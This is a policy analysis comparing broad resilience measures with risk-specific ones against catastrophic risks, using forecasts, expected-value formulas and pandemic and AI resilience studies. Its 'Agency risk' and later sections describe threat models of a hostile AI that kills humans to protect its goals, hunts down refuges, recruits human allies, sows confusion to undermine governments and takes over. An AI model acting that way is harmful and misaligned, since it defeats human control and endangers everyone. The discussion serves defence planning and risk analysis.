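AI has the highest estimate in every column about extinction or existential catastrophe, but its share of the total varies. It is a little over half of Ord's summed risk and half of the experts' total. For the superforecasters, AI makes up 81 per cent of the extinction risk from the hazards they judged separately but only 38 per cent of the total, because their separate estimate of the total was more than twice the sum of the parts. Some of that excess may reflect hazards the separate questions left out, and some may be an artefact, since medians of different questions need not add up.

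There is even less agreement on how to rank the risks below AI. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the biorisk experts' estimate for engineered pathogens is a hundred times the superforecasters' estimate. The higher estimate comes from very few people, since only 14 biorisk experts answered the survey before the tournament and 7 answered the one after it.

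Risk is also much less concentrated when the outcome considered is a global catastrophe. In the last column of the table, AI accounts for less than a quarter of the total and nuclear war for nearly half. Ord's estimates shift in the same direction. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 per cent, fifty times his figure for an existential catastrophe caused by one. An advocate who cares only about extinction therefore has more reason to concentrate on one hazard than one who also wants to prevent a billion deaths.

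Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the two aims are closer than they look. They point out that nobody knows whether the survivors would rebuild if 99 per cent of humanity died. Philosophers have often treated extinction as vastly worse than such a catastrophe, but this is true only if the survivors would rebuild. If recovery is doubtful, the last column of the table is also relevant to existential risk.

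### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The participants had four months to persuade one another, with money at stake, but hardly anyone changed their views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if people were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were trying to confirm what they already believed. The paper reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how worried the others were.

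Recruitment probably widened the gap between the groups. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Wording can also affect estimates. In a survey of the public connected with the tournament, people who answered in odds gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times smaller for them, it would still change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

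By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The results, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, give reason to doubt the superforecasters' low figures on AI. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent.

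This suggests that the superforecasters' AI figures, which they last updated in October 2022, are out of date, but it doesn't show that the experts' figure for extinction is right. Over all the resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views about risk in 2100. Both groups gave higher estimates when the institute asked them to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

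### Surveys from 2023 to 2026

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts the results of the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. The 1,321 people who answered its question about how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up, so an advocate who uses it to calculate expected benefit will value work on AI at more than three times what the median implies. A slightly altered version of the question produced a mean of 50.5 per cent from an audience at Harvard before a public event on the subject. People who choose to attend such an event are not a representative sample, so the figure mainly shows how much the answer depends on who is asked.

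Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. Over three rounds, the panel divided probability among five levels of harm for each of 24 kinds of AI risk. If governments and companies added no further AI-specific safeguards, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10 per cent and all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

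These percentages look far higher than the tournament's, in which AI experts gave a 0.35 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI by 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues count a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, whereas the tournament required the death of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people. A severe cyberattack could meet the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone.

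The spread of the Delphi study's estimates is more useful than their level. If AI poses two dozen partly separate risks, a law against one of them, such as the use of AI to develop weapons, cannot be credited with reducing the whole of Ord's 10 per cent. Ord concentrates on an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions a gradual handover of power and deliberate misuse, and readers can't tell how much of the 10 per cent belongs to each.

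### When a specific measure does more than a broad one

Suppose that a specific measure removes a fraction *t* of one risk, *p*₁, and that a broad measure removes a fraction *b*ᵢ of each risk *p*ᵢ that it affects. If a government is certain to adopt and deliver either, the specific measure removes more risk when

*t* × *p*₁ > the sum of all *b*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ.

Neither outcome is certain. If *q* stands for the *a* × *d* of the earlier formula, the specific request is better when

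*q*(specific) × *t* × *p*₁ > *q*(broad) × the sum of all *b*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ.

Adding risks together like this is an approximation, because someone saved from one catastrophe may die in another, but the error affects both sides of the comparison in much the same way.

Ord's figures can be used to compare two hypothetical requests. An AI law would cut the 10 per cent risk from AI by a fiftieth and has a 10 per cent chance of adoption and lasting delivery. Its expected benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.02 percentage points. A reform of risk governance would cut all the non-AI risks, which sum to about 9 per cent, by a two-hundredth and has a 50 per cent chance of adoption and lasting delivery. Its expected benefit is 9 × 0.005 × 0.5, or about 0.022 percentage points, which is very slightly more than the AI law's.

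The effect sizes and chances are made up for illustration, and small changes to them change which measure is worth more. The AI law is worth more if its chance rises from 10 to 12 per cent, if it cuts AI risk by 2.5 per cent instead of 2, or if the reform's chance falls to 40 per cent. It is also worth more if the reform can do nothing about unforeseen risks, which lowers the reform's benefit to 0.014 points. But if the reform also lowered AI risk by the same half of one per cent, it would be worth more than twice as much as the law. Ord's margin of error is larger than any of these changes. If AI risk is a third of his estimate, the law is worth about 0.007 points, and if it is three times his estimate, the law is worth 0.06.

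The formula is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Multiplying every *p* by the same number doesn't change the comparison, because the number appears on both sides. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists about how much danger the world is in doesn't affect the choice between broad and specific measures.

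Disagreement about each risk's share of the total, however, can change which measure is better. Suppose, again with invented effects, that a DNA-screening law would cut the risk from engineered pathogens by a tenth, an audit unit would cut every risk by half of one per cent, and both were equally likely to be adopted and to last. On Ord's figures, the law removes 0.33 percentage points of risk and the unit 0.095, so the law removes more than three times as much. On the superforecasters' extinction figures, the law removes 0.001 points and the unit 0.005, so the law removes only a fifth as much.

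*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues for concentrating on the largest risk because of what it calls a magnitude gap. If the largest extinction risk is one in 100,000 a year and the next is one in 10 billion, cutting the first by a tenth raises the chance of survival more than halving all the others. The arithmetic is right, but published estimates rarely show a gap of that size. On Ord's figures, cutting AI risk by a tenth removes one percentage point of risk, while halving all the other risks removes about 4.5. On the superforecasters' figures for the separately listed hazards, the two reductions are almost equal.

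The largest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high, an effect that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ord's 10 per cent for AI could be correct, but an advocate who works on AI because it has the highest estimate should expect some of that figure to be error. The case for a broad measure depends on a sum of estimates, in which errors partly cancel unless they are all in the same direction.

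For engineered pathogens, experts have at least estimated *t*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent. The figure rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In that scenario, safeguards on AI models together with a legal duty to screen DNA orders and customers cut the estimated risk by about two-thirds, to 0.4 per cent.

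That is a far larger effect than the ones invented above, but it is still opinion, and it is for a package of measures that includes screening. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far short of extinction, and a group able to cause extinction might well be able to evade screening. The baseline may already be too low, because the experts said the risk would rise to 1.5 per cent a year if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Most of them hadn't expected that before 2030. There seems to be no comparable estimate for an audit unit, so *b* remains a guess.

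### Which layer to strengthen

The three-layer model offers another way to break a risk down. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability of extinction from a given hazard as

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c*, *g* and *e* are its chances of getting past prevention, then response, then resilience. Halving any of the three halves *p*. They conclude that planners should ask which factor they can halve most often for the money, and should ignore the size of the reduction in percentage points.

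If *c* is 20 per cent, *g* is 50 per cent and *e* is 1 per cent, then *p* is 1 in 1,000. Lowering *c* by ten percentage points has the same effect as lowering *e* by half a point, although it looks like a much greater achievement: either brings *p* down to 1 in 2,000. For large asteroids, little can be done to lower *g*, because a global catastrophe is almost certain once one has hit. The money should go to deflecting asteroids, which lowers *c*, and to securing food, which lowers *e*.

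How widely to spread the money depends on how much there is. Suppose the first halving of *c* costs £1 billion and each further halving costs twice as much as the one before, while the first halving of *g* costs £3 billion and the first halving of *e* costs £5 billion. With £3 billion, the best choice is to halve *c* twice. With £15 billion, spending everything on prevention buys four halvings and divides the risk by 16, while three halvings of *c* and one each of *g* and *e* cost the same and divide it by 32. A small budget can therefore go to one layer, but a large one should be spread across them because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

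An advocate with one request controls a very small part of a government's large budget, and does best to ask for whatever is cheapest given what the government already funds. The conclusion that all three layers deserve support is therefore advice about the whole portfolio, and a campaign that asks for one measure in one layer is consistent with it.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors state that they "remain silent on the optimal allocation of resources between different risks", so their rule doesn't choose between the DNA law and the audit unit, but it does help fill in the break-even condition. Cutting *c*, *g* or *e* by some fraction cuts *p* by the same fraction, which can serve as *t* or *b*ᵢ. Prevention often lowers *c* for only one hazard, because hazards such as asteroids and viruses start in different ways. A food reserve lowers *e* for every hazard that kills mainly by starvation.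 Measures that act late in a catastrophe are therefore often broader, although someone still has to check that the measure lowers *e* for each hazard. The paper also leaves out interactions between layers. For example, travel restrictions may slow a pandemic's spread but also delay research on a treatment.

### Why catastrophes can't be valued one at a time

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck (2015) prove that society may be better off averting only some catastrophes, even if each project to avert one is worth its cost when considered alone. This can happen when the catastrophes and the projects are large compared with the economy. In such cases, the usual economic method of comparing each project's benefit with its cost and recommending every project that passes can go badly wrong.

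They measure the value of averting a catastrophe by *w*, the largest share of its consumption that society would give up permanently to be rid of the danger. The cost of doing so is another permanent share, *τ*. They assume, as economists usually do, that an extra pound matters less to people the richer they are. For one common choice of how fast it loses value, their rule simplifies to choosing the set of projects with the highest score, where

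score = (1 + the sum of *w*/(1 − *w*)) × the product of (1 − *τ*),

and doing nothing scores 1. The benefits add up while the costs multiply.

For example, suppose society would give up half its consumption to avert a first catastrophe, and doing so costs 20 per cent. It would give up 30 per cent to avert a second, which costs 25 per cent. The first project scores 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, and the second scores about 1.07, so each is better than doing nothing, which scores 1. Together they score about 1.46, which is worse than the first project alone. After paying for the first project, society has less left to give up. It also expects a richer future because the first danger has gone, so the losses from the second matter less.

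A project that averts both catastrophes brings two benefits for one cost. If it cost the same 25 per cent as the second project, it would score about 1.82, higher than any other option. This example illustrates the economic case for sharing remedies, but it assumes that the shared project works fully against both catastrophes.

The result has little bearing on most of what advocates ask for. The costs in the example are enormous, but a DNA-screening law or an audit unit would cost a tiny fraction of one per cent of national income. At that scale, a project whose benefits are many times its cost is worth doing whatever else the government does. Martin and Pindyck's warning applies to much larger requests, such as halting a whole technology or rebuilding the world's energy system.

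A similar problem arises on a smaller scale when the budget is fixed. Baum and Barrett rank actions by how much each lowers the probability of global catastrophe per pound, and note that choosing among them is a knapsack problem. Choosing the action with the best return first can remove less risk in total. With £10 million to spend, an action that costs £6 million and removes 7 units of risk gives the best return per pound, but two actions that cost £5 million and remove 5 units each would together remove 10. For advocates, the limit is usually how many requests a minister will listen to, which favours requests that each achieve a lot, even if they cost the government more per unit of risk removed.

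### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask whether the United States should spend more on reducing catastrophic risk if it counts only the ordinary benefits to its own citizens. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war to get a total risk of about 17 per cent for the century and 1.85 per cent for the next decade. On these figures, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

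Their proposed package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and they judge that it would lower the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The benefit is $1.27 trillion at $7 million a life, the lowest value the US transport department uses. It is still $646 billion when discounted at 7 per cent a year, as if all of it came at the end of the decade. The benefits come to more than 20 times the cost with a higher value of life, a lower discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic.

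The calculation depends on the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the present world and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That seems reasonable if the risk is 1.85 per cent a decade, since the package would have to remove only about a thirtieth of it to cover its cost. If the true risk were 0.25 per cent a decade, the package would have to remove about a quarter of it. The superforecasters' figures don't rule out a risk this low, because a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people falls between the two outcomes they forecast in severity.

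The calculation for pandemics is better supported, and it doesn't depend on a forecast about extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had about one pandemic that severe in a century. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the biological part of the package costs.

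The package is less informative about the choice between broad and specific measures than its size suggests. By the itemised costs, about 94 per cent of the money goes to biological risks, mostly for vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for pathogens. AI safety and governance get about 3 per cent, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley may well be right that governments can't yet usefully spend more on AI, but their ratios are for the whole package and don't establish that any one part is worth its cost. The package also includes nothing like an audit unit. The nearest figure for general preparedness is a median of about four dollars in benefits for each dollar spent, from a 2016 review of ordinary disaster projects cited in *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*. Projects against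 ordinary disasters may not do as well against extreme ones.

### Resilient foods and refuges

Economists have looked more closely at resilient foods, which fall between broad and risk-specific measures. A nuclear war, a very large eruption or an asteroid could each fill the upper atmosphere with particles and ruin harvests for years, but people could still produce resilient foods, such as mushrooms grown on wood, with little sunlight. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce (2016) used an earlier estimate of about a 1 per cent chance each year that the world loses a tenth of its food production, and calculated the cost of planning for, researching and developing such foods. Their upper estimate was $400 per life saved, far less than aid programmes usually pay.

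Denkenberger and colleagues (2022) then compared resilient foods with research on AI safety, counting effects on the long-term future. One version of their model, which used answers from a survey of researchers on catastrophic risk, gave about 99 per cent confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on food, and about 86 per cent for the hundred-millionth dollar. Food can do better in the model even if AI is a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war, as Ord estimates, because the model also counts catastrophes that stop short of extinction but leave civilisation permanently worse off, and because almost nobody was funding work on food.

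Denkenberger helped to found an organisation that promotes resilient foods. Many of the inputs to his model are judgements about events that have never happened. His confidence levels describe the spread of results within the model, so they don't account for the chance that the model is wrong. The low cost per life assumes that governments would use the plans and that trade and industry would survive well enough to carry them out.

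*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates civilisations over a thousand years. The outcome depends most on the share of resources a society regains after a collapse and how fast it uses them up. The paper suggests that using fewer resources may matter at least as much as reducing hazards, but the model's design makes a different result unlikely. Five of the ten scenarios have no external hazard, and every collapsed society eventually recovers, so the model cannot measure the value of preventing extinction.

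Refuges are harder to justify by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A self-sufficient shelter would lower *e* for several hazards, but Beckstead has argued that one more would add little, because submarine crews, isolated peoples and existing shelters already give humanity some protection. Resilient foods could save billions of people alive today, whereas a refuge would save only its few occupants and, if they managed to rebuild, the generations after them. Shulman and Thornley therefore class refuges as "pure longtermist goods", which do little for the present generation, and think governments should pay for them only as far as citizens are willing to fund the survival of future generations.

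## What general resilience can do about engineered pathogens and frontier AI

Refuges and food reserves help only against catastrophes that people can wait out. AI and engineered pathogens, the two hazards advocates single out most often, account for about 70 per cent of the summed risk in Ord's estimates, so a broad measure that did nothing about either would address less than a third of the total. Technical assessments show at which points in each catastrophe broad measures could help.

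### The course of an outbreak

An engineered pandemic starts with an accident or an attack, and laboratory safety rules and DNA screening act only at that point. Synthetic DNA is the most straightforward way to make a modified pathogen, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The report also cites a study of 375 AI tools for biology, which found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards. Few of those tools would refuse a dangerous request, so the purchase of DNA is one of the few points at which anyone checks for misuse.

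Once people are infected, the pathogen's origin matters much less. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an engineered pandemic as a cascading risk, one that grows through many moderate steps instead of a single large jump. Each step is another chance to interrupt it.

The American research institute RAND (2025) examined three kinds of airborne pathogen that would strain existing defences. A fast one would spread before anyone could develop and distribute a vaccine. A silent one would spread widely before people had symptoms, so doctors would notice it late. A saturating one would multiply and persist in the environment, so avoiding infected people would not be enough. RAND analysed physical defences that do not depend on knowing the pathogen: respirators and air decontamination against the fast one, early detection against the silent one, and protective equipment and safe zones against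 the saturating one.

Routine wastewater monitoring tests for a set list of viruses and misses anything else. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect an organism nobody was looking for. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes a network called CASPER, which collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. Its data followed the same trends as clinical figures for Covid-19 and influenza, which is good evidence that the method can track common viruses but weaker evidence that it would catch a rare new one early.

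*Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* explains that sequencing everything gives a laboratory less depth on any one target. The method also needs a large amount of the pathogen's genetic material, which can be hard to separate from background noise, according to *Can Wastewater Surveillance Enhance Genomic Tracking of Climate-Driven Pathogens?* CASPER's sites cover 13 million people, about 4 per cent of the US population, so an outbreak could easily begin somewhere else. Even so, an early warning can be very valuable. If infections double every three days, there are only one thirty-second as many when a warning comes 15 days sooner.

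A warning saves lives only if people can then slow the spread. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would infect six others, that respirators block 60 per cent of transmission, and that cleaner indoor air blocks 60 per cent of what remains. Either measure alone would reduce the six to 2.4, and the outbreak would keep growing. Together they would reduce it to 0.96, and the outbreak would slowly shrink. Defences that seem inadequate individually can therefore work in combination. But even defences that work against every airborne pathogen may be too weak to stop the most contagious ones. If each person would infect 12 others, the same two measures would reduce that number only to 1.92, and the outbreak would still grow.

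In the meantime, people still need food and power, as they would in almost any catastrophe. In a pandemic, the weak point is staff. Bengio and colleagues give a smaller example from New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still delayed because airline employees could not get to work. A power company facing a lethal airborne virus would have the same problem on a larger scale, and a continuity plan written for storms would not solve it, because operators would need respirators they trusted. General continuity therefore depends on equipment that only people worried about pathogens are likely to buy.

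Vaccines and drugs usually come last. A factory that can quickly switch between vaccines is a broad capacity, but each vaccine is specific. *The four pillars*, an October 2025 essay on defence against engineered pathogens, argues that stockpiling treatments for a list of known threats is unsafe because a capable enemy can change the pathogen. It cites Soviet work on a strain of plague resistant to more than 15 antibiotics. The essay proposes relying first on three pillars, which are protective equipment, physical barriers and sterilisation in buildings, and detection that works for any pathogen. Rapidly developed treatments are the fourth. It presents the plan as a hypothesis, which is fair because no country has tried all of it.

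Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, would severely test general resilience. The Hoover Institution warns that they would probably evade many immune mechanisms in people, animals and plants. Respirators and filtered rooms might protect people but not crops, so food reserves would matter as much as any medical measure.

The table below shows how far each measure reaches.

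| Measure | Natural outbreak | Laboratory accident | Deliberate release | Other catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | No | Hardly | Yes, if the attacker has to buy DNA | No |
| Laboratory safety and security rules | No | Yes | Partly, against theft and insiders | No |
| A vaccine against one pathogen | Only that pathogen | Only that pathogen | Only that pathogen | No |
| Untargeted sequencing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
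| Respirators and clean indoor air | If airborne | If airborne | If airborne | A few, such as volcanic ash |
| Continuity of food and power | Yes, if staff can work | Yes, if staff can work | Yes, if staff can work | Most |

No obvious line separates specific measures from broad ones. DNA screening covers many pathogens but only one way of obtaining them, and respirators protect against pathogens of any origin, but only those that spread through the air. Much of the most promising work is on measures between the two extremes, which would help in almost any pandemic but not against an asteroid. RAND considers targeted investments of this kind feasible for a single government.

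### Resilience to AI misuse and accidents

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, could cause harm in more ways than a pathogen can. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk try to control which capabilities companies develop and who can use them, and argued that society should also prepare for the capabilities that spread anyway. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that some developers release systems without safeguards and that users can cheaply remove safeguards from other systems, especially open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thieves could also steal a model that its developer meant to keep private.

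Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by four functions. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe before it happens, and absorption keeps critical services running during it. Recovery restores normal life afterwards, and adaptation reduces the damage from the next shock. A hospital could resist an AI-assisted cyberattack by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb it by isolating infected computers and switching to backup systems, and recover by restoring files from offline copies. Reporting the incident so that other hospitals could fix the same flaw would be adaptation.

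Three of the four groups of measures they list target particular harms: biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and fake or manipulative content. The biological group includes DNA screening under "resist", although it is clearly prevention in the three-layer scheme. The examples for fake content range from media literacy to legal liability for people who spread it. An advocate who asks for "societal resilience to AI" could therefore get a collection of risk-specific measures.

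The fourth group of measures applies to several kinds of AI harm. It includes outside audits before a system's release, human approval of critical decisions, protocols for responding to incidents, insurance, and common standards. Most of these would do nothing about a pandemic or an eruption. Some measures aimed at a single AI harm are more useful outside AI. A hospital's offline backups, for example, would help after a fire or an ordinary software failure as well as after an attack.

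Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on whether these measures work in an AI context, and they drew their examples from harms that did not involve AI. This matters less for cyberattacks. Offline backups should work about as well whether a person or an AI wrote the malicious software, so decades of experience with cyberattacks are a reasonable guide. There is much less experience with other risks, such as many AI systems interacting in a financial market.

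Using AI for defence may also help attackers. A program that finds flaws in software lets a company repair them and lets a criminal exploit them. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep tool reportedly stopped an attempt to use a previously unknown flaw, which suggests that defenders can sometimes act before attackers succeed. In biology, however, one study that Bengio and colleagues cite suggests that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

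Still, general resilience should do some good against most misuse and accidents. AI may make these more frequent or severe, but society has to cope with the same kinds of damage as before, such as sick people, broken networks and interrupted supplies.

### Agency risk

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. None of their four groups of resilience measures is devoted to it, although human approval of critical decisions would be relevant. Their separate chapter on loss of control deals mostly with technical work, such as detecting whether a system has goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. They add that the danger depends on how critical a deployed system's surroundings are, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A government could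 limit all three, for example by keeping AI systems away from the controls of a power grid, but that would be a risk-specific measure.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain why ordinary resilience may fail here. They identify three main ways a catastrophe could directly kill everyone. It could be everywhere at once, like a burst of gamma rays. It could travel with people, as a virus does, which makes it a vector risk. Or an agent could deliberately try to reach everybody, which they call agency risk. Their main example is an AI agent that kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives, though the agent could also be a group of people.

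Unlike volcanic ash or a virus, an agent such as a hostile AI system could anticipate how people plan to survive and act against those plans, for example by searching for grain stores and submarine crews. Publishing plans improves a government's response to a flood but could worsen its response to such a system. Agency risk therefore pushes *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, towards 100 per cent, and a factor that high is hard to halve. That favours preventing a takeover, or stopping one early, over preparing to survive it. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors suggest that continuously staffed underground refuges might offer some protection against agency risk, but that depends on the adversary being unable to find or enter them.

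Engineered pathogens are an intermediate case because a virus cannot plan around a country's defences, but its designer may have read about them and chosen its properties accordingly. Defences that do not depend on a list of pathogens are harder to evade this way.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates adversarial losses of control from accidental ones, such as when AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, or when a society depends on AI too heavily to switch it off. General resilience can help much more in accidental cases. For example, a water company whose staff can still run the pumps by hand can turn off a malfunctioning AI system and keep supplying water.

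Gruetzemacher also argues that resilience can help in adversarial cases, by making governments more willing to take drastic emergency action. To stop an AI system that had escaped control, a government might have to shut down infrastructure its own citizens rely on. Ministers would hesitate if they expected the shutdown to kill large numbers of people. Food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power would reduce the harm, so ministers would be more likely to act in time. Some of the broadest measures could therefore help against the largest single risk on Ord's list, even though they have no direct effect on AI systems.

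The benefit depends on how often such action would be both necessary and effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency shutdown would prevent disaster in one takeover attempt out of ten, and that better reserves would raise the chance that ministers order it in time from 30 to 50 per cent. The reserves would then remove 2 per cent of the takeover risk, as much as the hypothetical AI law discussed earlier. If a shutdown would work in only one attempt out of a hundred, the reserves would remove 0.2 per cent.

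The true figure may be low, because Gruetzemacher leaves aside how a government would detect and verify a loss of control, and an intelligent adversary would have good reason to interfere with both. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, raised this difficulty in Toronto in November 2026. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the problem was the AI or a government abusing it. Grain reserves would not help a minister who didn't know whether there was an emergency. Clear authority and practised procedures for making such decisions, which are part of risk governance, might help a little.

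### The disagreement of November 2026

A measure's value also depends on when it starts to work, and in November 2026 well-informed people disagreed widely about how much time was left.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, and call resilience "the most neglected component today". One reason they give is that highly capable models will remain widely available, so defences cannot rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They also use the essay to launch a research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have an interest in presenting it as neglected.

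Whether resilience is neglected depends partly on one very large pledge. Most of the commitments that Bengio and colleagues list, such as £4 million in grants from Britain's AI Security Institute and $10 million from Anthropic for work on AI's economic effects, are small compared with the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. But the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion. Bengio and colleagues say the money is for several causes, including technical solutions to AI resilience, while Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the foundation has committed the sum to "societal resilience in the age of AI". If most of it does go to resilience, money may soon be less scarce than good projects and people to run them. However, the money would come from a body tied to an AI company, and it could not replace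 a government's authority over hospitals or power grids.

Christiano is more alarmed. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the decisions that matter on Earth and people would be unable to stop them. He put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This figure is higher than his takeover estimate because a system with that ability might not use it. Christiano had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, so he probably knows more than most outsiders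 about the state of the technology, but his estimates, like Ord's, are still one person's judgements.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a similarly urgent view in a different way. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their projected dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

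They published quickly and warned of possible errors. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given such an acceleration less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November, so either the model was poor or something very unexpected had happened. Their earlier forecasts, by contrast, had predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in their best-known scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. Continuing at 65 per cent would put the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, which is still very soon by the standards of institutional reform.

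Some of the evidence on the two sides is compatible. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. METR's estimate covers the pace of a whole company whose staff direct and check the AI. Agents that cannot write an acceptable paper alone might still double the company's pace.

The deeper disagreement is about whether slow adoption limits AI's dangers as well as its benefits. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Its example is a sepsis-prediction tool that seemed accurate in development but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. That is good evidence about medicine, and probably about misuse that depends on many people adopting a tool. It is weaker evidence about Christiano's scenario,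 in which a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be beyond human control before anyone adopts it.

### Lead time

A reform that takes ten years to start working cannot help with a risk that peaks in three. The table below compares two hypothetical measures over 20 years. The slow reform starts to work in year 11 and then cuts each year's risk by a fifth. The quick measure starts to work in year 2 but cuts each year's risk by only a tenth. The figures are percentage points of catastrophic risk removed, and the total risk is about the same in every row.

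| How the risk is spread over 20 years | Slow reform | Quick measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 4% a year in years 1–3, then 0.5% a year | 1.0 | 1.65 |
| 4% a year in years 11–13, otherwise 0.5% a year | 3.1 | 2.0 |

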